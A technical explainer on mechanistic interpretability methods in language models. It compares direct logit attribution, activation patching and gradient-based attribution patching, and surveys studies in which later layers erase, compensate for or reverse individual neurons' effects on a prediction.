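In the three smallest models, heads to which DLA gives about +0.8 have a total contribution slightly below zero, so removing them slightly raises the average margin. In the two smallest models, holding the later heads fixed brings the total contribution almost back to the direct contribution, which is strong evidence that the later heads cause the reversal. In the larger models, more of the lost direct contribution shows up in the output when the heads are removed, partly because these models suppress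 the correct name less to begin with. Copy suppression lowers the margin by about 1.1 in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so in the larger models there is less suppression for the removal to undo.

The table shows that later layers can reverse the sign of a margin contribution in a trained model, but the reversals are small, and −0.03 is close to zero. The experiment also removed groups of heads and used only one type of templated prompt. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the total with the later heads held fixed is twice the direct contribution, so components outside the selected set must also respond in a way that adds to the damage.

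Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, compared direct and total effects in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla as it answered multiple-choice questions with A, B, C or D. They measured how much each component raised the correct letter's logit above the average of the four letters. Of the 5,120 heads and 80 MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the positive direct effects. When they patched each of these 45 components' activations into a run on another question, the total effect tracked the direct effect "only somewhat".

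The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for this, but they suggested that later layers may weaken logits that are too strong, that mixing activations from two prompts may have side effects, or that freezing the normalization scale may distort the DLA scores. Head 18 in layer 24 had a total effect far above its direct effect because it moves information about the correct option to the last token, and later heads use it to find the matching letter.

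They point out that indirect effects could in theory make a component's total effect opposite in sign to its direct effect. But they selected components for their positive direct effects, so the comparison leaves out those that directly favour a wrong letter. It also treats each MLP layer as one unit, so a layer's moderate score can combine the effects of neurons that help and neurons that hurt.

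### Erasure without any intervention

Later layers also erase signals in unmodified runs. McGrath and colleagues inferred this from MLPs that pushed against the top token. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, traced one case in GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer with layers numbered from 0. They measured how much of the output of head 2 in layer 0 remained in the residual stream after each step. It stayed almost intact until layer 2, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed 90.7% of it.

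To test whether the six heads were responding to the first head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the first head's output from the information that the six heads copy. After layer 2, 91% of that output remained, compared with 12% in the unmodified run. They take a possible explanation from earlier work by Elhage and colleagues: the residual stream has limited room, so some components may clear away information once the layers that need it have used it.

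Direct logit attribution (DLA) overstates the first head's effect on the logits because later heads erase most of its output. On average, this erasure removed about 61% of the head's apparent contribution. For the model's two most probable tokens, the head's DLA scores had a correlation of −0.70 with those of the erasing heads' responses to it.

The researchers also wrote four prompts to make DLA misleading. They picked tokens that the head's output happens to favour, such as " bottom", and wrote texts in which the model correctly predicts them. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". According to DLA, the head raised " bottom" over " top". But its DLA score barely changed when they fed the head unrelated text, while the scores of four other high-scoring heads changed greatly. The head favours " bottom" over " top" by nearly the same amount on any text, so it would probably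 look harmful under DLA on a prompt where " top" is correct.

This test shows that the head's score gives no information about the cupboard. It is weaker evidence of erasure than cutting the path to the erasing heads, because it compares DLA scores rather than the model's actual logits. Subtracting the head's average output would also remove a constant push, even if no later head erased it. The path-cutting experiment, however, covers only one head in one small model.

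Partial cancellation between neighbouring layers seems to be common in larger models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show this. When they scaled a layer's output up or down before the next layer received it, the opposition grew or shrank roughly in proportion. They suggest that one layer adds several candidates and the next removes the unsuitable ones, but they didn't test this explanation.

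Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, traced the cancellation to individual neurons and came to a different conclusion. In a gated MLP, a closed gate still lets through a small negative multiple of what the neuron detects. If the neuron's output weights point in roughly the same direction as its input weights, the neuron then subtracts a little of the direction it detects. In ten gated models, 62% to 83% of the gates were closed at a typical token. Together, these small subtractions make the next MLP shrink the average direction in the residual stream by 15 to 46%, depending on the model.

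The next MLP shrank the previous layer's output from a different token at least as much as its output from the same token, so the shrinkage isn't specific to the current token's output. To test the cause, Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model, while gradually removing the negative part of its gate function. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs rose from −0.18 to +0.02, while the same training with an unchanged gate function left it at −0.17. The gate function is therefore a better-supported explanation than selective rejection, and a later layer cancelling part of a push towards a distractor is weak evidence that the layer is singling out a wrong answer.

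Shrinkage of this kind doesn't reverse the sign of a neuron's effect on the margin. If later MLPs removed 30% of the invented neuron's output, its contributions of 0.6 and 1.5 would become 0.42 and 1.05, and its effect on the margin would go from −0.9 to −0.63. A reversal requires later components to change the two logits unequally, as in the numerical example. Individual directions differ widely from the average, and the next MLP amplifies between a fifth and a third of them. Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured directions in the residual stream rather than margins, so their percentages don't predict how much of a particular neuron's contribution will remain.

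### What a small total contribution means

If a neuron has a large direct contribution but a small total one, the ablation result can be interpreted in two ways. One is that ablation understates the neuron's role. When the mains supply fails and a backup generator starts, the lights stay on, even though the mains had been powering them. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) identifies the Hydra effect and backup heads as examples of what philosophers of causation call preemption. A test that removes one cause at a time will systematically miss causes that have a substitute. The other interpretation is that ablation is correct, because the model's prediction doesn't depend on the neuron, which is what someone deciding whether to delete it needs to know.

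Rushing and Nanda leave open which of these is a component's "true effect". The answer seems to depend on whether the later component erases or compensates. With erasure, the neuron adds 1 and a later component subtracts 0.7 in response, both in the unmodified run, so the total of +0.3 describes the neuron's effect on the prediction better than the DLA score does. With compensation, the later component adds 0.7 only when the neuron is ablated, so the DLA score of +1 correctly describes the unmodified run, and the total of +0.3 measures how much the logit falls when the neuron is removed.

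*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for dormant backups by ablating each candidate twice, once with the primary components in place and once after removing them, and ranking the candidates by how much the effect grows. For the compensating component in the earlier table, the contribution would rise from 0 to +0.7. An erasing component's contribution would also rise by 0.7, from −0.7 to 0, so telling the two apart requires the first measurement as well as the difference.

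It isn't clear why models have backups. Researchers first suspected dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but Chinchilla 7B also has backups, and DeepMind trained it without dropout. Rushing and Nanda think several heads may be able to do the same task, and that later ones do it only if it still needs doing. In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers also copy names on ordinary text, and they start copying on IOI prompts when they receive the input the name movers normally get. But heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to have backups.

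Some repair may also be an artefact of the intervention. Ablation can produce combinations of activations that no text would produce, and training doesn't prepare the model for them. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the norm of the residual stream the most, or freezing the normalization scale. They are less worried about repair when researchers are searching for the components that matter to a task, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and stand out even if later layers repair a good part of the damage. This is much less reassuring for researchers who need the sign of a component's effect.

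Most of these experiments removed heads or layers. Removing a single neuron is a smaller change, so it seems less likely to activate a dormant backup. But erasure doesn't need a large change. In the numerical example, the later neuron reverses the sign of the first neuron's effect whether the first neuron's activation is 0.1 or 3, as long as the later neuron's response is proportional to that activation.

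## Which neurons have been found to point one way and act another?

Ahmad and colleagues selected neurons by the tokens that their output weights promote or suppress, then patched them to test whether they help or hurt the correct answer. Many neurons whose tokens relate to truth or falsity hurt it. This doesn't by itself show a conflict between direct and total effects, because a neuron's tokens don't determine the sign of its direct contribution on a given prompt.

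### Neurons chosen by their tokens

In the experiment, instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B judged short factual statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, as "The Colosseum is in Paris" differs from "The Colosseum is in Rome". For each model, Ahmad and colleagues kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs. The correct token is "true" for a true statement and "false" for a false one, and the distractor is the other token.

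They used only the weights to choose what to patch, selecting output vectors whose most promoted or suppressed tokens include words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie", in English or other languages. Most of the selected vectors belong to single MLP neurons, and most of the rest are parts of attention heads' outputs. They then replaced each vector's activation with its value on the partner statement and measured the change in the margin.

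In each model, patching one or two neurons, which the paper calls the core, more than halved the margin summed over the two statements of a pair. In Llama, the core is neuron 11065 in layer 18 (L18.n11065), which promotes "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false". Patching it lowered the margin from 7.78 to 3.67, or by 53%. The drops in the other three models were 54%, 55% and 57%.

Ahmad and colleagues describe these percentages as the core's share of the total effect, but they can exceed 100%. Patching every activation at once would swap the two statements completely and turn Llama's 7.78 into −7.78, a change of 15.56. The core neuron accounts for 4.11 of that change, or 26%, which is still remarkable for one neuron out of 458,752.

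### Similar tokens, opposite effects

The tokens a neuron promotes don't determine whether it helps. Of the seven core neurons in the four models, five promote words such as "true" or "right" and two promote words such as "no" or "False", yet all seven raise the margin on both true and false statements. In Qwen's layer 22, neurons 9609 and 4538 both promote "false", but on true statements neuron 9609 contributes +0.29 and neuron 4538 contributes −0.03.

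Many of the other selected neurons lower the margin on both kinds of statement, including all of those below except Qwen's L24.n8308, which raises it:

| Neuron | Promotes | Suppresses | Contribution, true statements | Contribution, false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama L23.n8972 | word fragments | "lie", "lies" | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| Gemma L38.n7088 | "wrong" | code fragments | −1.42 | −0.72 |
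| Gemma L38.n854 | code fragments | "true" | −0.18 | −0.28 |
| Qwen L27.n13033 | word fragments | "false" | −2.86 | −2.88 |
| Qwen L27.n4228 | code fragments | "true", "truly" | −0.84 | −0.87 |
| Qwen L24.n8308 | "yes" | unrelated words | +0.16 | +0.49 |
| Mistral L31.n8773 | "false" | word fragments | −0.77 | −0.75 |
| Mistral L31.n13669 | word fragments | "true" | −1.93 | −2.08 |

A neuron that promotes "false" can hurt on false statements because the patch measures only the difference between the neuron's activations on the two statements. Suppose each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the logit of "false" and nothing to that of "true", and the neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Assume also that later layers don't respond to the neuron and that the normalization scale is 1.

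| Statement | Activation | DLA | Contribution by patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| False | 1 | +0.5 | −1.0 |

On the false statement, the neuron adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, so DLA gives it a positive score. Patching in the activation of 3 would add 1.5 instead, so the neuron's actual activation leaves that logit 1.0 lower than the patched one would. The neuron promotes "false" most when the answer is "true", so patching scores it as harmful on both statements.

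### Which of these are conflicts between direct and total effects?

Mistral's L31.n8773 is in the last layer, so its patching result is a direct effect, apart from any change in the normalization scale. It promotes "false" and contributes about −0.8 on both kinds of statement, so it must on average be more active on true statements than on false ones, like the neuron in the example. Qwen's L27.n13033 is also in the last layer, but it suppresses "false", so it must be more active on false statements. Patching it changed the normalization scale by at most 0.5%, which would move a margin of 12 by only 0.06, too little to explain a contribution of −2.9.

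These two neurons therefore oppose the correct answer directly, and DLA would agree with patching if its baseline were the neuron's activation on the partner statement. The usual baseline is zero. With that baseline, if the neuron's activation has the same sign on both statements, DLA gives the neuron opposite signs because the correct token and the distractor are swapped. Patching gives a last-layer neuron the same sign on both, so the two methods disagree on one statement. This is the baseline effect described for the Louvre prompt. It applies to helpful neurons too, and it should occur in any task where two prompts swap the correct token and the distractor.

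For neurons in earlier layers, later components could also reverse the sign of the direct effect. Gemma's L38.n7088 has three layers after it. We can't tell from its tokens and total contribution whether such a reversal happens, because its direct contribution depends on its activations on the two statements as well as on its weights. The same is true of every other neuron in the table that isn't in the last layer.

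### How a neuron's sign depends on the core

Ahmad and colleagues also measured how each contribution changes when the core's signal weakens. They used the dose scale described earlier, on which +1 is the core neuron's clean activation, −1 is its activation on the partner statement, and 0 is halfway between. For each pair of statements and each dose, they

1. held the core at that dose while running the model on both statements;
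2. recorded the later neuron's activation on the partner statement;
3. inserted that activation into the run on the original statement;
4. subtracted the resulting margin from the margin with only the core changed.

The later neuron's contribution, E, turned out to follow a nearly straight line:

```
E = own + γ × dose
```

*Own* is the neuron's contribution when the core no longer distinguishes the two statements, and γ is the change in that contribution per unit of dose. For Mistral's L31.n8773 on true statements, both are −0.40. The line therefore gives −0.80 at a dose of +1 and zero at −1, close to the measured −0.77 and +0.02. In the unmodified model, half of this neuron's opposition comes from its response to the core.

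We would expect a straight line if the later neuron responds in proportion to the core. At a dose of 0.5, the core's activations on the two statements differ by half as much as usual. This halves the part of the later neuron's difference that comes from the core and leaves the rest unchanged. A dormant backup's contribution would instead stay flat until the core's signal became weak, and then rise.

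Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +0.5 and −0.5. The predictions were typically off by 9% of the contribution's range. Because the test doses lie between the fitted ones, the result supports a smooth response but doesn't rule out a gentle curve. Beyond −1 the contributions usually level off, so the line holds only for activations in the natural range.

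Of the 81 selected directions that come after a core neuron, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 49 of these are single MLP neurons. The paper calls the 52 directions with negative slopes counterweights, which offset part of the core's signal, and the 16 with positive slopes relays, which pass it on. A counterweight can still help overall. For example, Mistral's L29.n8705 has an *own* of +0.25 and a slope of −0.05, so it contributes about +0.20 in the unmodified model.

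A neuron's contribution changes sign when the line crosses zero. The next table gives the strongest examples, with contributions summed over the true and false statements:

| Neuron | Unmodified model (dose +1) | Core at its partner's activation (dose −1) | Core pushed four times as far (dose −7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama L23.n8972 | −0.10 | +0.04 | +0.25 |
| Gemma L38.n7088 | −2.1 | +1.1 | +3.9 |
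| Qwen L27.n13033 | −5.7 | −1.0 | +8.7 |
| Mistral L31.n8773 | −1.5 | +0.1 | +3.2 |

The change from −2.1 to +3.9 compares two states of the core, so it isn't a disagreement between projection and patching. The dose of −7 is far outside what ordinary statements produce, and Ahmad and colleagues don't treat contribution sizes at such doses as calibrated. At −1, where the core's activation is natural, the reversal is clear in Gemma, tiny in Llama and Mistral, and absent in Qwen. About 20 of the 68 directions change sign between +1 and −1. Most of these are in Llama, where none of the selected directions contributes more than about 0.1 in the unmodified model.

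With the core at a dose of −1, Gemma's average margin on true statements is still positive, at 1.55. Patching L38.n7088 as well reduces it to 1.08. Because of this reversal, a researcher who dismissed the neuron as harmful in the unmodified model would be wrong about its role after an intervention on the core. The intervention changes the input the neuron receives from earlier layers, but not its output weights or position.

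The pattern doesn't come from instruction tuning alone. In Gemma before that training, L38.n7088 went from −1.0 to +3.8 over the same range of doses. Ahmad and colleagues also found that they could partly predict the size of the slope by comparing the core's output weights with the later direction's input weights, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across the 81 directions. But this predicts only the size, so it can't distinguish counterweights from relays.

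The preprint covers one main task and measures one token position. The line also fitted seven of the ten attention heads that could be tested on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, all of them counterweights, but this is only weak evidence about neurons. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions because their tokens were readable, and they say the ratio of 52 to 16 is specific to this selection, so it doesn't imply that three-quarters of a model's neurons are counterweights.

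### Toxic weights and negative activations

A neuron can also write in the opposite direction to its output weights when its activation is negative. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) found that this is common. The paper studied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a training method that makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. One explanation of how DPO reduces toxic language was that it weakens a few neurons that promote swear words.

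Yang and colleagues measured what each neuron writes by projecting it onto a toxicity probe rather than onto the unembedding. The probe is a vector trained to separate toxic comments from others using the model's final residual stream. A positive projection means the neuron moves the stream in the toxic direction, but it doesn't give the neuron's contribution to any particular margin. The two kinds of projection are related, since the tokens closest to the probe were mostly swear words.

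To test the explanation, they took the 256 neurons in each model whose output weights were most similar to the probe. They set these neurons' activations in the original model to their average values after DPO. A classifier then scored the text the model generated from 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic language.

| Model | Original toxicity | After patching the 256 neurons | After DPO | Share of DPO's reduction |
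|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

Weakening the neurons with the most toxic output weights thus explains between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction. Most of the rest came from small changes across the MLP layers. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved the stream less in the toxic direction after DPO, or more in the opposite direction, and the others did the reverse. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups:

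| Output weights | Activation before DPO | How the activation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Positive | Falls |
| Toxic | Negative | Becomes more negative |
| Anti-toxic | Positive | Rises |
| Anti-toxic | Negative | Moves towards zero |

In the second group, the output weights point in the toxic direction, but the neuron's activation is negative, so it subtracts them from the stream. If the activation goes from −0.10 to −0.12, the neuron subtracts more of the toxic direction. In the fourth group, the weights point away from toxicity, but the negative activation makes the neuron add to it. These two groups make up about half of the toxicity-reducing neurons in the three larger models and 90% in GPT-2 Medium. Their output weights alone would give the wrong sign for their contribution, but DLA takes the activation into account.

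When the researchers patched all four groups together, toxicity fell below DPO's level in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral and came close to it in Llama and Gemma. This comparison favours the patch because the four groups exclude every neuron that DPO moved in the toxic direction. As a check, the researchers patched those excluded neurons separately, and toxicity rose in all four models.

In these experiments, the projection predicted the direction of the total effect, which is some evidence that later layers don't usually reverse what neurons write. But each patch changed tens of thousands of neurons or more, and a group can have the expected effect even if many of its members don't. A neuron's label also depends on the choice of probe. When Yang and colleagues replaced the single toxic direction in GPT-2 Medium with three, most neurons aligned with some of the three and opposed others.

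### Good and bad neurons in multiple-choice questions

In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that work against the correct option in multiple-choice questions. They used LLaMA 2-7B, LLaMA 2-13B and Baichuan 2-7B on four tasks: classifying names, splitting sentences into phrases, judging sentiment and commonsense reasoning.

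They scored each neuron by moving its activation from zero to its actual value in 16 steps. At each step, they calculated how strongly the correct option's probability responded to a small change in the activation. The score is the average response multiplied by the neuron's actual activation, which approximates the effect of zero ablation with later layers recomputed. Neurons with positive scores are classed as good and those with negative scores as bad.

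The probability in this calculation is the correct option's share among the four options, not among all tokens in the vocabulary. A neuron that raises all four letters equally therefore gets a score of zero. An earlier method that used the whole vocabulary often picked neurons that raised right and wrong options together. On 300 questions about names, doubling the activations of the neurons it chose increased the correct option's probability by 139% on average, but also the wrong options' probabilities by 106%. Adjusting the good and bad neurons that Li and colleagues chose increased the correct option's probability by 184% and reduced the wrong options' by 21%.

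Li and colleagues also shuffled the options, because a model can choose the right letter by chance. A neuron that always promotes "C", for example, would score as helpful on any question where C is correct, even if it has nothing to do with the task. For each of five questions per task, they made three shuffled versions and added up each neuron's scores across them. They discarded any neuron that ranked among the most helpful on one question and among the most harmful on another. This makes the remaining sets more reliable, but it removes neurons whose effect changes sign depending on the prompt.

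They then set neurons' activations to zero or doubled them, changing 100 neurons at a time, about 0.03% of the MLP neurons in the smaller models. The table gives the average relative change in accuracy over the four tasks:

| Intervention | LLaMA 2-7B | Baichuan 2-7B | LLaMA 2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good neurons set to zero | −42% | −46% | −23% |
| Bad neurons doubled | −45% | −29% | −26% |
| Good neurons doubled | +14% | +19% | +8% |
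| Bad neurons set to zero | +11% | +19% | +4% |

A relative gain of 11% would raise an accuracy of 56% to about 62%. Randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, so the scores identify neurons that matter, and their signs are right on average. But the signs aren't always right, since setting LLaMA 2-7B's bad neurons to zero lowered its accuracy on the phrase-splitting task instead of raising it. Results for groups of 100 neurons also don't show that each neuron's effect matches the sign of its score.

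Whether a neuron helps or hurts accuracy can depend on the task. In LLaMA 2-7B, an intervention on sentiment neurons raised sentiment accuracy by 10.7% but lowered commonsense reasoning accuracy by 11.8%. An intervention on commonsense neurons raised commonsense accuracy by 10.7% but lowered sentiment accuracy by 18.3%.

Li and colleagues didn't project the neurons onto the vocabulary, so their results don't show whether the bad neurons directly promote wrong letters. A bad neuron might instead weaken a later component that promotes the right one. The score also combines three distractors, so a neuron can count as good if it lowers two wrong options a lot, even if it raises the third slightly more than it raises the correct option and so narrows the margin between them.

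### How common are sign conflicts?

A neuron's output weights and its actual contribution often have opposite signs. In three of Yang and colleagues' models, this was true of about half of the neurons whose toxic contribution fell. DLA with a baseline of zero and patching from a matched prompt should also disagree often, as the true-or-false task shows. Both kinds of disagreement can occur without any response from later layers.

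It is much less clear how often later layers reverse the sign of a neuron's direct effect. None of these three studies counted reversals across all of a model's neurons. Ahmad and colleagues patched single neurons but chose them for their tokens, while Yang and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested groups. The group results suggest that reversals aren't widespread enough to dominate the combined effect, but a large minority of neurons could still change sign.

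A useful count would compare each neuron's direct and total contributions to the same margin, measured from the same baseline. It would also record their sizes, because many neurons have contributions so close to zero that a slight change could reverse their sign without affecting the prediction. Measuring the total contributions exactly in a model the size of Llama-3-8B would require 458,752 patched runs for each prompt and token position.

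## Can a gradient estimate replace patching every neuron?

Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the result of activation patching for every neuron in a model at once. The estimate takes very little compute and is close for most neurons. It is least reliable when a neuron's direct and indirect effects oppose each other, as when a neuron raises a distractor and later layers lower it again.

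### The cost of patching every neuron

Patching every neuron at every token takes a very large number of runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on one 1,024-token prompt. Averaging over many prompts multiplies the number of runs.

Patching every neuron is more manageable in smaller models. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patched every neuron in three of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers. On one GPU, this took 53 to 125 seconds per layer for each prompt, depending on the task. At that rate, patching the whole model would take roughly 40 to 90 minutes per prompt. Attribution patching took 0.3 seconds per layer.

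### A first-order estimate

Let M(a) be the margin when the neuron's activation is a and everything after it recomputes, and let a′ be the replacement activation. A first-order Taylor approximation treats the margin as a straight line with the slope it has at a:

```
contribution  =  M(a) − M(a′)
M(a′)         ≈  M(a) + (a′ − a) × M′(a)
estimate      =  (a − a′) × M′(a)
```

The slope M′(a) is the gradient, which is how much the margin changes per unit of activation when the activation changes very slightly. If the margin changes linearly with the activation between a and a′, the estimate is exact.

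One backward pass from the margin computes the gradient for every neuron at every token. With one forward pass on each prompt to record the activations, the estimate takes three passes, however many neurons the model has. The gradient doesn't depend on the replacement activation, so the same backward pass works for zero, a corpus average or any number of counterfactual prompts. Nanda proposed the method under this name in *Attribution Patching*, but other researchers had already used similar formulas to decide which parts of a network to prune.

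### The direct and indirect parts of the gradient

A small change in a neuron's activation reaches the logits by the direct path and by every route through later layers. By the chain rule, the gradient is the sum of what arrives by each route:

```
M′(a)  =  w · (u_correct − u_distractor) / s      (direct path, s frozen)
          + one term for each set of later layers that a route passes through
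```

Kramár and colleagues write the gradient as a sum with one term for each path from the neuron to the output. A neuron with three layers after it has eight terms, one for the direct path and seven for paths through different combinations of the later layers.

For a neuron in the last MLP, only the first term remains, so with a baseline of zero and a frozen normalization scale, the estimate is a × w · (u_correct − u_distractor) / s, which is the formula for DLA. For the invented neuron, it is 3 × (−0.3) = −0.9. When a later neuron responds in proportion, as in the reversal example, the gradient is −0.3 + 0.4 = +0.1 per unit, and the estimate is +0.3, the same as the activation patching result.

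If the scale isn't frozen, the direct term also includes the neuron's effect on the scale, which a straight line approximates poorly. For example, the last-layer neuron with a DLA score of +0.15 had a total contribution of −0.17 because it raised the scale from 1.8 to 2. If its output is orthogonal to the rest of the stream, attribution patching with the scale included gives −0.42, which has the correct sign but is about two and a half times the actual contribution. The scale hardly changes when the neuron is weakly active and rises faster as its activation grows, so the slope at full activation overestimates the total change.

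### A threshold can reverse the estimate

Suppose that in the reversal example the later neuron fires only when the first neuron's activation exceeds 2. Its activation then rises by 0.8 for each further unit, and each unit of its own activation still takes 0.5 off the distractor's logit. The table compares the actual margin with the straight line that attribution patching draws from an activation of 3:

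| First neuron's activation | Later neuron's activation | Actual margin | Margin on the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 (unmodified) | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Changing the first neuron's activation from 3 to 0 raises the margin to 2.5, so its true contribution is −0.5, made up of −0.9 through the direct path and +0.4 through the later neuron. The gradient at 3 is still +0.1, so attribution patching estimates the contribution as 3 × 0.1 = +0.3. This estimate is positive, which would mean the neuron helps, but DLA and activation patching both give a negative contribution.

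The gradient is correct for small changes. For example, lowering the activation from 3 to 2.5 narrows the margin by 0.05. The error comes from extending that slope below 2, where the later neuron is inactive and no longer offsets the push towards the distractor. A researcher who compared DLA with attribution patching would conclude that later layers reverse this neuron's direct effect, although activation patching shows no reversal.

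One remedy, called integrated gradients, is to average the gradient over the whole path from 3 to 0. Li and colleagues use this method, with 16 steps, to score good and bad neurons. In the example, the gradient is +0.1 over a third of the path and −0.3 over the other two thirds. The average is −0.167, and multiplying by 3 gives the true effect of −0.5. But to isolate one neuron's effect, the researcher has to move that neuron alone along the path, and each point on the path requires another forward and backward pass.

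### Cancellation between direct and indirect gradients

A gradient estimate can be badly wrong even without a threshold if a neuron's direct and indirect contributions nearly cancel, because a modest error in one is then large relative to the total. Suppose the direct contribution is −0.9 and the indirect contribution is +0.8, so the total is −0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total is −0.9 + 0.88 = −0.02, a fifth of the true size. If it overestimates that part by 20%, the estimated total is +0.06, which has the wrong sign.

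Kramár and colleagues identify such cancellation as one of the main reasons why attribution patching misses important components. Their repair, GradDrop, removes the later layers from the gradient one at a time:

1. Choose a layer and set the gradient through its output to zero, so that no route through that layer counts.
2. Recalculate the estimate for every neuron.
3. Repeat for every layer in the model.
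4. Add up the absolute values of a neuron's estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one.

The divisor is one less than the number of layers because a neuron's estimate is always zero when its own layer is removed. Suppose the neuron with an estimate of −0.02 is in a 12-layer model and its whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Removing that layer leaves the direct effect of −0.9. Removing the neuron's own layer leaves 0, and removing any of the other ten leaves −0.02. The GradDrop score is (0.9 + 10 × 0.02) / 11 = 0.1, five times the size of the original estimate, so the neuron is much less likely to be missed.

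GradDrop adds absolute values, so it can't show whether the neuron helps or hurts. It also doesn't measure the size of the total effect, and its match with the true 0.1 here is a coincidence. It needs one backward pass per layer.

Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on neurons in Pythia-12B. The prompt named Barcelona as the city, and the correct completion was "Spain". The replacement activations came from the same prompt with Beijing in place of Barcelona. They ranked the neurons by estimated effect on the log probability of "Spain" and compared the ranking with exact patching. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the important neurons that plain attribution patching had underestimated most.

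They also divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons that had a direct effect. For the three most serious misses that GradDrop corrected, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. A ratio of 5.35 means that the indirect effect opposed the direct one and was 4.35 times the size of the total if the direct and total effects had the same sign, or 6.35 times if they had opposite signs. The ratio ignores signs, so it can't show which case applies. The neuron with a ratio of 0 had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect routes.

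Cancellation often depended on the particular pair of prompts. When Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts that call for "a" or "an", GradDrop helped less, and they recommend plain attribution patching for neurons in that setting. Their full method, AtP*, also recalculates the exact attention weights when the patched component is a head's query or key, the vectors that determine where the head attends. This correction doesn't help when the patched component is a neuron that changes attention in later layers.

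These results show that gradients are good at finding neurons with large effects. The results provide little evidence on whether the estimated signs are correct, because Kramár and colleagues averaged absolute values and compared ranks. They also didn't test how closely the estimated sizes match the true ones.

### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series, which uses the second derivative M″(a), the rate at which the slope itself changes:

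```
corrected estimate  =  (a − a′) × M′(a)  −  ½ × (a − a′)² × M″(a)
reliability score   =  size of the second term / size of the first term
```

A score near 0 suggests that the straight line is adequate. At a score of 1, the correction is as large as the original estimate and can cancel it. A slightly larger correction can reverse the estimate's sign. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the path from a to a′ into equal steps, recalculate both derivatives at the start of each step and add up the results. If the margin is smooth, the bound on the remaining error shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

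The threshold example isn't smooth, since its slope jumps at an activation of 2. The next table compares it with a version in which the later neuron uses GELU, GPT-2's smooth activation function, applied to 0.8 × (a − 2):

| Later neuron | Gradient estimate | Reliability score | Corrected, one step | Corrected, two steps | True contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard threshold | +0.30 | 0 | +0.30 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
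| GELU | +0.32 | 1.75 | −0.24 | −0.56 | −0.54 |

With GELU, the correction gives the right sign in one step and a nearly exact estimate in two. With a hard threshold, the slope is constant near an activation of 3, so the second derivative there is zero and the correction does nothing. The score then makes the estimate look reliable when it isn't. Two steps give the right sign because the second starts below the threshold.

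Zhang and Wang tested the correction mainly on factual prompts in which they had replaced one token with a random one. They measured the effect on the log probability of the correct token. The results for neurons depended on whether they patched the input to the neuron's activation function or its output, which is what "activation" means everywhere else here:

| Model | Patched quantity | Median error of the gradient estimate | After the correction |
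|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Input | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Input | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| GPT-2 Small | Input | 32.8% | 12.1% |
| Pythia-410M | Activation | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Activation | 6.2% | 6.1% |

The correction removes more than half of the error when the gradient is taken at the input, but almost none when it is taken at the activation, where the error is already small. The activation is therefore the better place to take the gradient when estimating neuron contributions, and Kramár and colleagues took it there for the same reason.

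Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from nonlinearities later in the network, not from the patched component's own. The results for neurons suggest the opposite. Patching a neuron's activation instead of its input removes only the neuron's own activation function from the estimate, yet the error falls from about 35% to 4–6%. In the last layer of Pythia-410M, which has no heads or MLPs after it, the estimate for patching inputs still had an error of 38.9% on the logit difference. Zhang and Wang reject a correction based on the neuron's own curvature because it made the estimates far worse. But their formula for the correction leaves out how strongly the output responds to the neuron, so its failure isn't good evidence that the neuron's own curvature is unimportant.

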